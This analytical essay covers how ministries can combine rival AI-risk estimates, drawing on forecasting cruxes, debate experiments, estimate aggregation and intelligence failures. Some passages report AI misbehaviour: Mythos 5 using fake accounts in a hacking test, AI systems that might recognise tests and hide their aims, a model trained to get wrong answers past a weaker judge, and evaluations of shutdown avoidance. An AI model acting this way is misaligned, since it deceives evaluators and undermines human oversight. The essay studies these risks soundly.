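| By 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
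| Evaluators find that AI can replicate and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| The US economy grows by 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

Each group's most valuable crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. A respected colleague who changes position has probably seen new evidence, so this question is not entirely circular. But the median sceptic would not change their estimate at all if alignment researchers became less worried, so a question about one side's experts is a poor way to settle an argument between the two sides.

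Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that expectations for 2030 explain little of the disagreement. That holds for the questions they asked, taken one at a time, but they did not ask what would happen if several surprising answers arrived together. Some forecasts were also unstable. One question imagined two AI-caused disasters, the second worse than the first. The median concerned participant put the risk after such disasters at 37% in ten-minute forecasts, but at 17% when they spent an hour on the question. With more time, some may have realised that early disasters would also push governments to act.

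Participants on the same side could also interpret the same answer in opposite ways. Some concerned participants would have been reassured if evaluators found dangerous abilities, because it would show that the tests worked. Of all 22 participants, ten thought economic growth above 15% in a single year before 2070 would indicate higher risk, eight thought it would indicate lower risk, and four thought it would indicate neither. Teams should therefore agree on what an answer would mean before they spend money finding it.

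### The long run and the wider disagreement

The third explanation had more support. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics expected some important tasks to still need people, robots to improve slowly, and society to restrict or delay the most powerful systems.

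The groups' estimates were closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being.

| When one of these disasters first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

One group estimates the risk over the whole period at about 40%, and the other at about 30%. These similar figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because the groups were partly worried about different disasters. The concerned group put the chance of AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 at 12%, while the sceptics put it at 0.02%. Nobody has a track record of accurate forecasts as far ahead as the year 3000, either. A government choosing rules for the next decade would also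 care a lot about whether the danger comes this century or five centuries from now.

The fourth explanation is that the groups reason differently about unfamiliar events. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments usually fail. The concerned group tended to start from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. One concerned participant noticed that sceptics list the steps that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people list the steps that would all have to go right for it to survive. If each list has five steps with a 50% chance each, the sceptics' list gives about a 3% chance of extinction and the concerned group's list gives about 97%.

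This explanation fits the participants' comments, but the researchers didn't test it separately. They could have asked the same people about another technology with a theoretical case for disaster and little direct evidence. The same split would have made it much clearer that the disagreement went beyond AI.

### What has happened since

An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, published in November 2026, appears to have answered one of the questions early. The hypothesis is on both of the question's lists of famous problems, but a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers has to decide formally whether AI supplied the key parts of the solution. If the panel decides that it did, the sceptics, who gave this outcome a 20% chance, made a better forecast than the concerned group, who gave it 10%. By their own answers, neither group should then change its estimate of catastrophe much.

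Participants could react more strongly than they predicted. Concerned participants often expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several lowered them within weeks because policymakers were paying attention. Asking all 22 people for their estimates again now would show how well they had predicted their own reactions.

Another question was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its expensive AI systems after the system showed "power-seeking behavior", which could include autonomous hacking or manipulating people. It can be hard to tell whether such an event has happened. Mythos 5's use of fake accounts against a real developer was arguably power-seeking, but it happened in a hacking test, so a sceptic could say that the model was only doing its task. The answer also depends on whether Mythos 5's own developer then tried to disable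 or destroy it. Several other questions cannot be answered before 2030 because they rely on polls or panels planned for that year.

### Opponents who looked for agreement instead

Two widely read essays of April 2025 show a similar divide. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their coauthors expected AI to transform the world within a decade, with progress speeding up sharply once AI automated AI research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expected gradual change, as with earlier inventions. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, discusses why a middle ground is hard to find and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

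In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement anyway, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They looked for claims they both already accepted instead of trying to merge their forecasts. One was that nobody has solved AI alignment, so safety cannot depend on training alone. They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems on its own, that developers should be transparent and accept independent audits, and that governments should be able to track AI development. They opposed letting AI systems improve themselves without monitoring, and supported the spread of useful AI through the economy.

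A minister may find such a list more useful than a slightly smaller gap between two forecasts. If people who expect superintelligence and people who expect something like the internet both want independent audits, the minister can require audits without deciding who is right. But the two sides chose the points they could agree on, so the list is no evidence about which forecast is better. It also helps little with expensive measures, such as halting the development of stronger models, which may only make sense if one side's forecast is correct.

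Two projects from 2026 have related aims but are not strictly adversarial collaborations, because those aims do not require opponents to state in advance what would prove them wrong. Existential Risk Observatory's *Solving the Right Problem*, a joint project with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, reviews existing threat models to help researchers reach a consensus on them. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to steer a polarised argument towards two shared goals: a way for people to live alongside AI without losing meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to achieve this.

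### Did the 2023 project fail?

The project failed to bring the two estimates together. The final medians were still more than a hundredfold apart, and resolving the best crux for the median pair was expected to remove only about 5% of their disagreement. Some participants' answers also changed greatly depending on how long they thought about them.

Convergence between opponents' estimates is a poor measure of success. If the true risk is 0.1%, sceptics who move to 5% to be polite have made their estimates worse. Scientists who collaborate with their opponents also seldom give up their theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried it, about 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some of the last group had learned the conditions under which each side's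 theory held.

By that standard, the project was a partial success. It showed that these sceptics did not doubt that very capable AI would arrive this century, and that faster economic growth by 2030 would not resolve much of the disagreement. It also identified one test both sides cared about, whether AI can replicate and avoid shutdown. But nobody did the same work without an opponent, so it is unclear whether the collaboration was necessary. Careful interviews with each group might have revealed much of this with fewer resources.

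Joint questions can also miss the main dispute. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness, describes how researchers can end up testing side issues when they look for tests on which every theory makes a prediction. The 2030 deadline may have had a similar effect, because the participants disagreed most about what would happen after that date.

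A ministry could use the method without expecting its advisers to agree. Before they meet, each adviser would write down the probability that each proposed crux turns out to be true, and the risk if it does and if it doesn't. An analyst would check that the two risks, weighted by their probabilities, average to the adviser's overall estimate. The ministry could then pay for research on the questions that might push someone's estimate past the level at which the ministry would act. One of the sceptics wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", so that level may be lower than the public argument suggests.

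## Turning two one-sided cases into one probability

Advisers who have found their cruxes may still disagree, but the minister needs one estimate. A judge has to produce it from two cases, one from an attacking team and one from a defending team. Each team chose which evidence to include, so a judge who treats either case as a random sample of the evidence will be misled, even if every item in both cases is true.

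### Evidence that somebody has picked

Suppose the claim under review is that an AI model is safe, and researchers have run ten independent tests for a danger. Each test had a 30% chance of a positive result if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it is not. Before hearing any results, the judge puts the probability of the danger at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The attacking team then presents one positive result.

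To update, the judge multiplies the odds that the danger is real by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the danger is real divided by the probability of the evidence if it is not. The ratio depends on how the evidence reached the judge.

| What the judge knows | Chance of this if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
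| One test, picked at random, was positive | 30% | 10% | 3 | 13.6% |
| A team that could pick from ten results had a positive one to show | 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97.2% | 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65.1% | 1.49 | 7.3% |
| One of the ten was positive and the other nine were negative | 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ = 12.1% | 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 38.7% | 0.31 | 1.6% |

A positive result from a randomly chosen test changes the odds of danger from 1:19 to 3:19, a probability of 3/22, or 13.6%. But a team that can choose from ten results would probably have a positive one even if there were no danger, so its example is weak evidence. Once the judge learns that the other nine tests were negative, the full set of results favours safety.

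The defending team helps only if it fills in the missing results. If it just presents one negative result, the judge's estimate stays at 7.3%, because ten tests nearly always include at least one negative result. If the team can look up only three of the other nine results, and finds all three negative, the estimate falls to 4.2%. A judge should start by asking both teams how many tests anyone ran and how the rest turned out.

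### When rival advocates inform a judge

Sometimes a judge doesn't need the second team. If the judge knows that there were ten tests, and that the attacking team would have shown every positive result it had, a single positive result implies that the other nine were negative. The judge can then calculate the 1.6% probability from the attacking team's case alone.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) analyses this kind of reasoning for parties who provide verifiable information. It finds that competition between the parties may be unnecessary if the judge thinks strategically, knows the subject well and knows what each party wants. If the judge lacks these advantages, competition is not generally enough to bring out all the relevant information. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce how much the judge needs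 to know beforehand. For example, if a judge arrived at 5.5% by wrongly believing that there had been only five tests, the defending team would have a strong reason to correct the mistake by producing the other negative results.

Trusting an advocate makes things worse. In the model in *Strategic Argumentation*, a biased expert exaggerates more when the decision maker expects honesty.

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compared an arbitrator who hears both parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties was strictly better, even assuming the lone arbitrator was on average as well informed as they were. The advantage came from placing the burden of proof well.

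In an invented example, a developer has a 90% chance of holding proof that its model is safe if it is safe, and outside critics have a 20% chance of holding proof that it is dangerous if it is dangerous. Neither side produces any proof. The chance of this is 80% if the model is dangerous but only 10% if it is safe, so the likelihood ratio is 8, and an initial 5% estimate of the probability of danger rises to about 30%. The judge should count the lack of proof mainly against the developer, because the developer was more likely to have proof if its claim was true.

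Advocates may also search harder than a neutral investigator, as *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues. Suppose a ministry cannot see how hard its investigator works, so it promises a bonus if the report changes policy in either direction. The investigator soon finds evidence that the danger is greater than the ministry thought. Looking for evidence on the other side would take more work, and the investigator might lose the bonus if that evidence cancelled the first finding and left the policy unchanged, so the investigator stops looking. If the ministry instead hires two advocates and rewards each one only when policy moves their way, both have a reason to keep searching. *Sequential Advocacy* (2003) also argues for competing agents when a decision maker needs both the pros and the cons, because a single agent's conflicting findings cancel out.

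The argument depends on how the ministry pays. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, point out that Dewatripont and Tirole assume the decision maker can commit to payments based on the outcome. Without such payments, Kartik and colleagues found that experts can search less when they expect others to search too. A decision maker may then do better with one biased expert than with two, even if the second is biased the other way.

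*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) finds that when disclosure is costly, adding another party makes each one disclose less and can leave the decision maker worse off. When concealment is costly, adding a party makes each one disclose more. A ministry that wants two useful cases should therefore lower the cost of handing over test results and raise the cost of hiding them.

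Making concealment impossible could backfire, though. *Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) shows that someone who must reveal everything has no incentive to gather evidence in order to persuade, because new evidence should on average leave the judge's estimate unchanged. A regulator can avoid this problem by requiring tests as well as disclosure.

*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) compared an estimate based on each side's most favourable evidence with a neutral investigator's average of a sample. The parties know more, but the investigator is neutral. Neither method was always better, so even in theory the case for advocates depends on the circumstances.

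### How AI risk breaks the assumptions

Much of the evidence about AI catastrophes is not verifiable in the way these models require. A judge can check whether a test came out positive, but not whether a more capable AI would hide its aims. If an AI recognises tests and behaves well in them, negative results may be worthless as evidence. In the ten-test example, if nine of the tests would have been negative whether or not the danger was real, they no longer offset the one positive result, and the estimate goes back up to 13.6%.

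Some evidence doesn't exist yet. For example, nobody can test a model that a company will build in 2029, however large the reward for finding something. If neither team could have had proof, their failure to present any is uninformative, and the judge should stay at 5%.

Silence can also have an innocent explanation, such as the commercial secrecy behind some of Anthropic's redactions. If the developer in the burden-of-proof example would withhold proof of safety half the time for that reason, the chance that both sides stay silent when the model is safe rises from 10% to 55%, and the judge's estimate should be about 7% instead of 30%. An inspector allowed to read the secret material and confirm whether the proof exists would help a lot.

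The two sides rarely have equal resources, and a developer usually knows far more about its model than its critics do. According to Shin, improving an interested party's information helps more when the party already knows more. If that holds for AI, a small first grant to an ill-informed team may achieve little, so a ministry should either give the weaker team enough to become well informed or not fund it at all.

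The teams don't always disagree on the point that matters. In the 1976 exercise, both teams overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, so neither had a reason to produce evidence for the true figure.

### Experiments in which the right answer was known

Researchers have tested whether hearing two sides helps a judge who knows less than the debaters. Most of this work is about supervising AI. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker AI system decides between them. Experiments usually compare this setup with one in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer.

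In studies up to 2024, debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but did not consistently help otherwise (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*). The table covers some of the newer studies. Arrows show the percentage of correct answers before and after.

| Study | Judges | Questions | With debate | With the alternative |
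|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people | Claims about COVID-19 | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% (single adviser) |
| Carro and colleagues | People who were not experts | Little-known science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% (single adviser) |
| Carro and colleagues | The AI model Claude Sonnet 4 | The same | 85.3% → 78.9% | 84.4% → 76.6% (single adviser) |
| Jiang and colleagues | Various AI models | Expert-level exam questions | 49.2% after | 62.1% after (debaters look for their crux together) |

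*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result for human judges. Half of the judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical. Each judged several claims, some after questioning two AI debaters and others after questioning a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with the single adviser. The main danger of the single adviser was that it could talk people out of the right answer. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the adviser argued against it.

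Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic, which matters more for a risk estimate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the judges' probabilities, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after hearing the single adviser. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debate and worse after the single adviser.

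Carro and colleagues chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. The debate group improved significantly and the single-adviser group did not, but 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing on questions with two options.

The single adviser is also a weak baseline in both studies, because the researchers assigned it the wrong answer half the time, and an honest civil servant would be wrong less often. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer comparison. A strong AI model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its own answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the debate condition, a critic could agree or disagree with the answer.

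Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights right and wrong answers equally. It made no difference in the other two. Where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. One of these judges checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

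Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. This suggests that a ministry should pay for one good critique and a judge with time to check it before paying for a long exchange. The evidence is indirect because it comes from code and logic puzzles, whose answers a judge can verify, unlike most links in a threat model.

In Carro and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after hearing a debate, but Claude Sonnet 4 dropped by about six points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Both models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which may judge differently.

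In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two debating models look for the crux of their disagreement and let each adopt the other's answer. Judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate, and the method worked particularly well when the judge was much weaker than the debaters. However, the researchers assumed that the debaters were generally honest, and studied questions on which at least one debater started with the right answer. A judge who accepts whatever two experts agree on has no protection when both are wrong. A team with a commercial interest in the answer might also pretend to look for the truth.

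The order in which a judge hears the two cases can also sway the judgment. In a study using detective stories, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), people picked the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing that person spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. A judging panel can reduce this problem by having half its members read the attacking team's case first and the other half read the defending team's case first.

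Length can also sway a judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained an AI model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it for convincing a weaker judge. Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong answers past the judge. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer, but only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the answer was correct. Equal page limits would stop a rich team from overwhelming a poor one with longer arguments, although Kenton and colleagues note that short critiques leave out useful detail.

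In all these experiments, judges chose between answers that were usually about equally likely to be right. Catastrophes are rare, so one can remain unlikely even after a judge declares the danger real. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time, like the people in Rahman and colleagues' debates, and is equally good at recognising real and false dangers. If that judge declares a danger real, the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, which raises an estimate of 5% to only 11%. With 57.6% accuracy, it rises to 6.7%. A minister who hears that the attacking team "won" therefore learns fairly little about the size of the risk.

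### Why averaging the teams' numbers fails

Averaging the two teams' estimates can give the wrong probability, even when both teams update honestly on their own evidence. In the ten-test example, if both teams start from 5%, the attacking team, which has the one positive result, estimates 13.6%. The defending team, which has the nine negative results, estimates 0.5%. The average is 7.1%, more than four times the correct answer of 1.6%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 2.9%, which is closer but still too high.

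Both methods fail because the teams hold different pieces of evidence, and the pieces have to be combined. The judge should multiply the two likelihood ratios, 3 and 0.104, and apply the result to the starting odds once:

(1/19) × 3 × 0.104 = 0.0164, or a probability of 1.6%

Combining evidence can also produce a probability outside the range of the individual estimates. If two people each start at 5% and each see a different positive test result, both might move to 13.6%. Any average of their estimates is also 13.6%, but someone who knew both results would estimate 32%.

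Teams that know the judge will average their estimates have another reason to exaggerate. If the attacking team claims 30% instead of 13.6%, the average more than doubles, to about 15%, with no new evidence. Even if the teams were sincere, the average would still depend on whom the ministry picked.

### Four ways to reach a number

Unlike an average, a neutral judge's estimate can take into account how each item of evidence came to be in the case. For each item, the judge writes down how likely it would be to appear if the danger were real and if it were not. The judge counts items that depend on the same test as one item. The result depends entirely on one person's starting estimate and guesses about the likelihoods, so two competent judges could differ tenfold.

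A panel of judges reduces that dependence. Each judge reads both cases and estimates the probability alone, and then somebody combines the estimates. This is more defensible than averaging the teams' numbers, because the judges have all seen the same evidence and none of them is arguing for a side. Suppose five judges estimate 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 20%. The table shows the combined estimate under four methods, and how each result changes if one judge gives a more extreme estimate.

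| Method | The five estimates | If 0.1% becomes 0.001% | If 20% becomes 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 4.7% | 4.7% | 12.7% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Pooled log-odds | 1.2% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Range | 0.1% to 20% | 0.001% to 20% | 0.1% to 60% |

The highest estimate largely determines the ordinary average, and the low ones barely change it. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying estimates are, which limits the effect of a member who exaggerates. It also limits the effect of a member whose estimate is extreme for a good reason, such as having spotted a flaw that the others missed.

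To pool log-odds, an analyst converts each estimate to odds, averages the logarithms and converts the result back to a probability. Rosenberg and colleagues did the same with two people's estimates when they looked for cruxes. The step from 0.1% to 1% is large on this scale, which suits small risks, but one estimate close to zero can greatly lower the panel's combined estimate. The method can't be used if any estimate is exactly zero.

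A range shows the panel's disagreement most openly, but it is the least useful summary on its own. It depends entirely on the two most extreme estimates and tends to widen as the panel grows, and the minister can't tell from it whether the other members were near 1% or near 10%.

Experiments give some guidance on how a panel should work. When Carro and colleagues grouped human judges and took a majority vote after the debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. When they weighted the votes by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). Requiring panels of AI judges to reach a consensus cut their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

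In the pilot-selection experiment, by contrast, groups that talked for longer chose better, but the students in those groups each held different facts. Carro and colleagues' judges had all read the same debate and had little new to tell each other. Members of a panel on an AI threat model could share facts and question both teams together, then write down their estimates separately.

The members also need to make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of three AI judges, and the best panel was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the top judges got mostly the same questions wrong. Five human judges from the same research community, or five copies of one AI model, could also make the same mistakes.

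For most threat models, the best arrangement is probably to use both a neutral analyst and a panel. The analyst lists the evidence, including tests that neither team mentioned, and marks which items share a source. Each panel member uses the list to estimate the probability of every link and of the whole pathway. The report gives the median as the main figure, with every member's estimate beside it. As a check, the analyst also pools the members' log-odds. If the result differs greatly from the median, the analyst should find out what the extreme members know. No experiment has tested this arrangement on a catastrophic risk, and the evidence for its parts comes from questions that were much easier to settle.

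## What decision makers do with a contested estimate, and what the rules require

Decision makers can misread even a carefully combined estimate, or ignore the people who disputed it. Both have happened in governments that had made an effort to get a second opinion. In 2011, Barack Obama's advisers gave him several different probabilities that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular house, and he found them confusing. In 2023, an Israeli office whose job was to challenge military intelligence warned that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, but the official assessment did not change.

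### Abbottabad, 2011

American analysts found the house, a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, by following a man they suspected had been bin Laden's courier. The evidence was circumstantial, and the compound could also have belonged to another terrorist, a drug dealer or a wealthy recluse. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) reports that the question of whether bin Laden lived there came up in roughly 40 intelligence reviews and several meetings between Obama and his top officials. In March 2011 Obama asked his advisers to lay out the uncertainty as clearly as they could.

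| Who | Chance that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| Leader of the CIA team searching for him | Up to 95% |
| Most people in the discussion | About 80% |
| Michael Morell, a senior CIA official | 60% |
| A red team told to question the evidence | 30% or 40% |

Journalists reconstructed these figures afterwards, and their accounts differ slightly. The public radio station WUSF (2014), for example, reports that the lead analyst's estimate was 90% or 95%. A red team from the National Counterterrorism Center reviewed the evidence in the last days before the raid, leaving little time to follow up anything it found.

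Obama complained that the discussion had given him "not more certainty but more confusion", and he told his advisers that the odds were 50-50. He ordered the raid anyway, and bin Laden was there. Afterward, he described it on television as a "55-45 situation".

Morell said that everyone had seen the same intelligence and that their estimates differed because of their past experience. He had worked on the mistaken claims about Iraqi weapons nine years earlier and had become wary of partial evidence. His explanation was probably more useful than the numbers, because it meant that another briefing on the same facts would not bring the estimates together.

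Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a set of probabilities always implies a single one. They imagine two urns, one with 40% red marbles and the other with 80%. Someone who cannot tell the urns apart has a 60% chance of drawing a red marble. If the 80% figure seems twice as credible as the 40% one, the chance is 67%. Giving equal weight to estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% for Abbottabad produces 69%, compared with Obama's 50%. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that he gave the low estimates too much weight, since people tend to lean towards caution when estimates are uncertain and to say "50-50" when a question is complicated.

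Averaging is more defensible here than between rival advocates who hold separate evidence, because these officials had mostly seen the same material. The red team is the exception. Friedman and Zeckhauser would discount its estimate because its instructions pushed the number down. Giving that estimate half the weight of the others brings the average to 73%, and leaving it out brings the average to 78%. The red team's arguments should not be discounted along with its estimate. If it had found that somebody mistranslated the courier's phone calls, that finding would have deserved full weight. It would be better to ask a red team for the strongest case against the assessment and, separately, for the probability its members actually believe.

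The economist John Kay argues in *The Point Of Probabilities* that by "50-50" Obama meant he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not that the probability was 0.5. Kay may well be right about what Obama meant. But Obama would hardly have sent helicopters into Pakistan on a 5% chance, so the decision still depended on the probability being high enough.

Friedman and Zeckhauser would have given Obama one number and a statement of how far new information might move it, which they call its "responsiveness". Suppose the number is 60%. If another month of surveillance is equally likely to raise it to 90% or lower it to 30%, the president has a good reason to wait, unless bin Laden might leave or the secret might get out. If surveillance could only move it to 62% or 58%, waiting would achieve almost nothing. A president can't tell which of these situations applies from the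 usual labels of "low", "medium" and "high" confidence.

Catastrophic risks are harder to summarise this way because the estimates differ by larger factors. If one team estimates 0.1% and another 10%, a minister who finds them equally credible should act on about 5%, but a minister who finds the second team only a tenth as credible as the first should act on 1%. The answer depends almost entirely on how much to trust the higher figure. Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to make that judgement, because decision makers often know neither the evidence nor the people advising them.

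### Israel's devil's advocate

After the surprise attack of 1973, a commission of inquiry recommended that Israeli military intelligence create a devil's advocate unit. The unit is known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is likely". Its officers write papers against the prevailing assessment, including some on dangers that nobody else considers likely. They can send these papers to the head of military intelligence and other senior decision makers, but they cannot change the official assessment.

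In September 2023 that assessment was that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet in Gaza. The unit's head disputed it four times in a week, according to a letter the officer wrote that December. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* quotes the letter. The officer argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. The officer made this argument in papers sent to military and political decision makers on 21 and 26 September, at an annual intelligence conference on the 26th, and in front of the head of military intelligence on the 27th. On 7 October Hamas attacked, killing at least 1,195 people and abducting 251.

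The officer wrote the letter after the event and claims in it to have been right, but superiors could easily have checked its dates and recipients. The Cipher Brief's *One year later lessons from Israel’s October 7 intelligence failures* also reports the two papers. It adds that senior officials ignored them and that the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff.

Israel's leaders had other warnings. In *7 October*, Bar (2024) counts two strategic warnings from military intelligence and two from Shin Bet, the internal security service, with another due to go out on 8 October. Bar distinguishes a strategic warning that such an attack could happen from a tactical warning of a specific attack. The devil's advocate gave a strategic warning. An official could accept that Hamas might soon start a confrontation, expect a few days of rocket fire, and make no changes at the border.

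The unit's role may also have made it easy to dismiss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office whose job is to object warns before 90% of wars but also in 60% of quiet months. Its warning is only 1.5 times as likely when war is coming, so it should raise a 1% estimate to just 1.5%. An analyst who warns before 40% of wars but in only 2% of quiet months misses more wars, but their warning should raise the same 1% estimate to 17%. To judge fairly how the officials treated the September papers, we would need to know how often the unit had given false alarms. An opposing team should therefore record its objections and how strongly it believes each one.

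Sincere dissenters did no better in 2023, however. Shortly before the attack, a sergeant in an Israeli signals intelligence unit warned senior officers that Hamas's plan was no longer just on paper, but a lieutenant colonel thought it sounded imaginary. The sergeant had specific evidence and had not been assigned to dissent, so the label "devil's advocate" cannot fully explain why warnings were dismissed.

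*Early Warning Revisited*, a study for the Israel Defense Forces, blames both the intelligence community and the senior command for a continuing failure to see that their ideas about Hamas no longer fitted the situation. The Cipher Brief recommends training all analysts to question assumptions instead of relying on a few designated contrarians. That would help the analysts, but the officials who ignored the papers were more senior. Requiring those officials to reply in writing would have put more pressure on them. An official who rejected the paper of 21 September would have had to explain what Hamas would be doing differently if it were not deterred. Soldiers watching the border were already reporting signs of an attack, so the official might have looked at their reports again after answering that question.

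### Other ways a critique gets lost

A team told to find the most dangerous plausible reading will produce one, and people who see its report without those instructions, as happened when Team B's findings leaked, can mistake that worst case for a forecast. Ordinary caution can also inflate an estimate. An analyst who believes a risk is 1% may write 3% to be safe, and a cautious minister may then double it to 6%. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend keeping caution out of the probability and applying it to the decision. A minister can reasonably forbid something that carries a 1% risk without anyone inflating the figure.

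A reader can also take a wide range to mean that nobody knows anything. But a range matters only if it includes the point at which the decision changes, and officials can often calculate that point:

risk at which a measure pays for itself = cost ÷ (share of the risk it removes × harm)

Suppose that, in the invented threat of criminals using AI to black out a power grid, the blackout would do $100 billion in harm. An order making grid operators separate their control machines from their office networks would cost $200 million and halve the risk, so it would pay for itself if the risk without it is above 0.4%. If one team estimates 0.5% and another 5%, both figures justify the order even though they differ by a factor of ten. If the teams estimate 0.1% and 0.6%, only the higher figure justifies it, and the minister has to work out which team is right.

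Dissent can get lost in a summary. In October 2002 American agencies produced a secret estimate on Iraq's weapons and a public version of it. The secret estimate recorded the Energy Department's doubt that Iraq had bought certain aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The public version mentioned only that some specialists disagreed, so its readers could not tell that the doubters included the department with the government's experts on nuclear equipment.

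Sometimes an exercise serves only to defend a decision already made, as Senator Gary Hart suspected of Team B. Late timing is one sign, though it does not prove bad faith. The counterterrorism red team looked at Abbottabad days before the raid, and METR gave its verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 after the public had been using the model for weeks. A better check is to have the official write down beforehand what result would change the decision. If no result would, the ministry does not need to pay for the exercise.

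### American rules on alternative analysis

The September 11 attacks and the Iraq mistakes led Congress to pass the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. The act requires the Director of National Intelligence to assign someone to ensure that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", also called red-team analysis, where appropriate. Another official must review finished reports and check, among other things, whether they separate evidence from assumptions and express uncertainty properly. Analysts who think that politics or bias has distorted a report can take the problem to a designated official.

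Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, turns these duties into standards for every agency's analysis. Analysts must identify and assess plausible alternatives to their main conclusion, especially when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would have serious consequences. They should also name indicators, which are observations that would make an alternative more or less likely. Under this standard, an assessment that Hamas was deterred would have listed signs that would suggest it was not.

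The directive also addresses part of what confused Obama. It forbids analysts to state the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the judgement in the same sentence, so they should never write "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely". Analysts who use words for probabilities must choose from a fixed scale on which "likely", for example, means 55% to 80%. The scale suits ordinary intelligence questions better than catastrophes, because its lowest band, "almost no chance", runs from 1% to 5%. Estimates of 0.6% and 0.01% both fall below that band, so an AI threat model needs to give probabilities as numbers.

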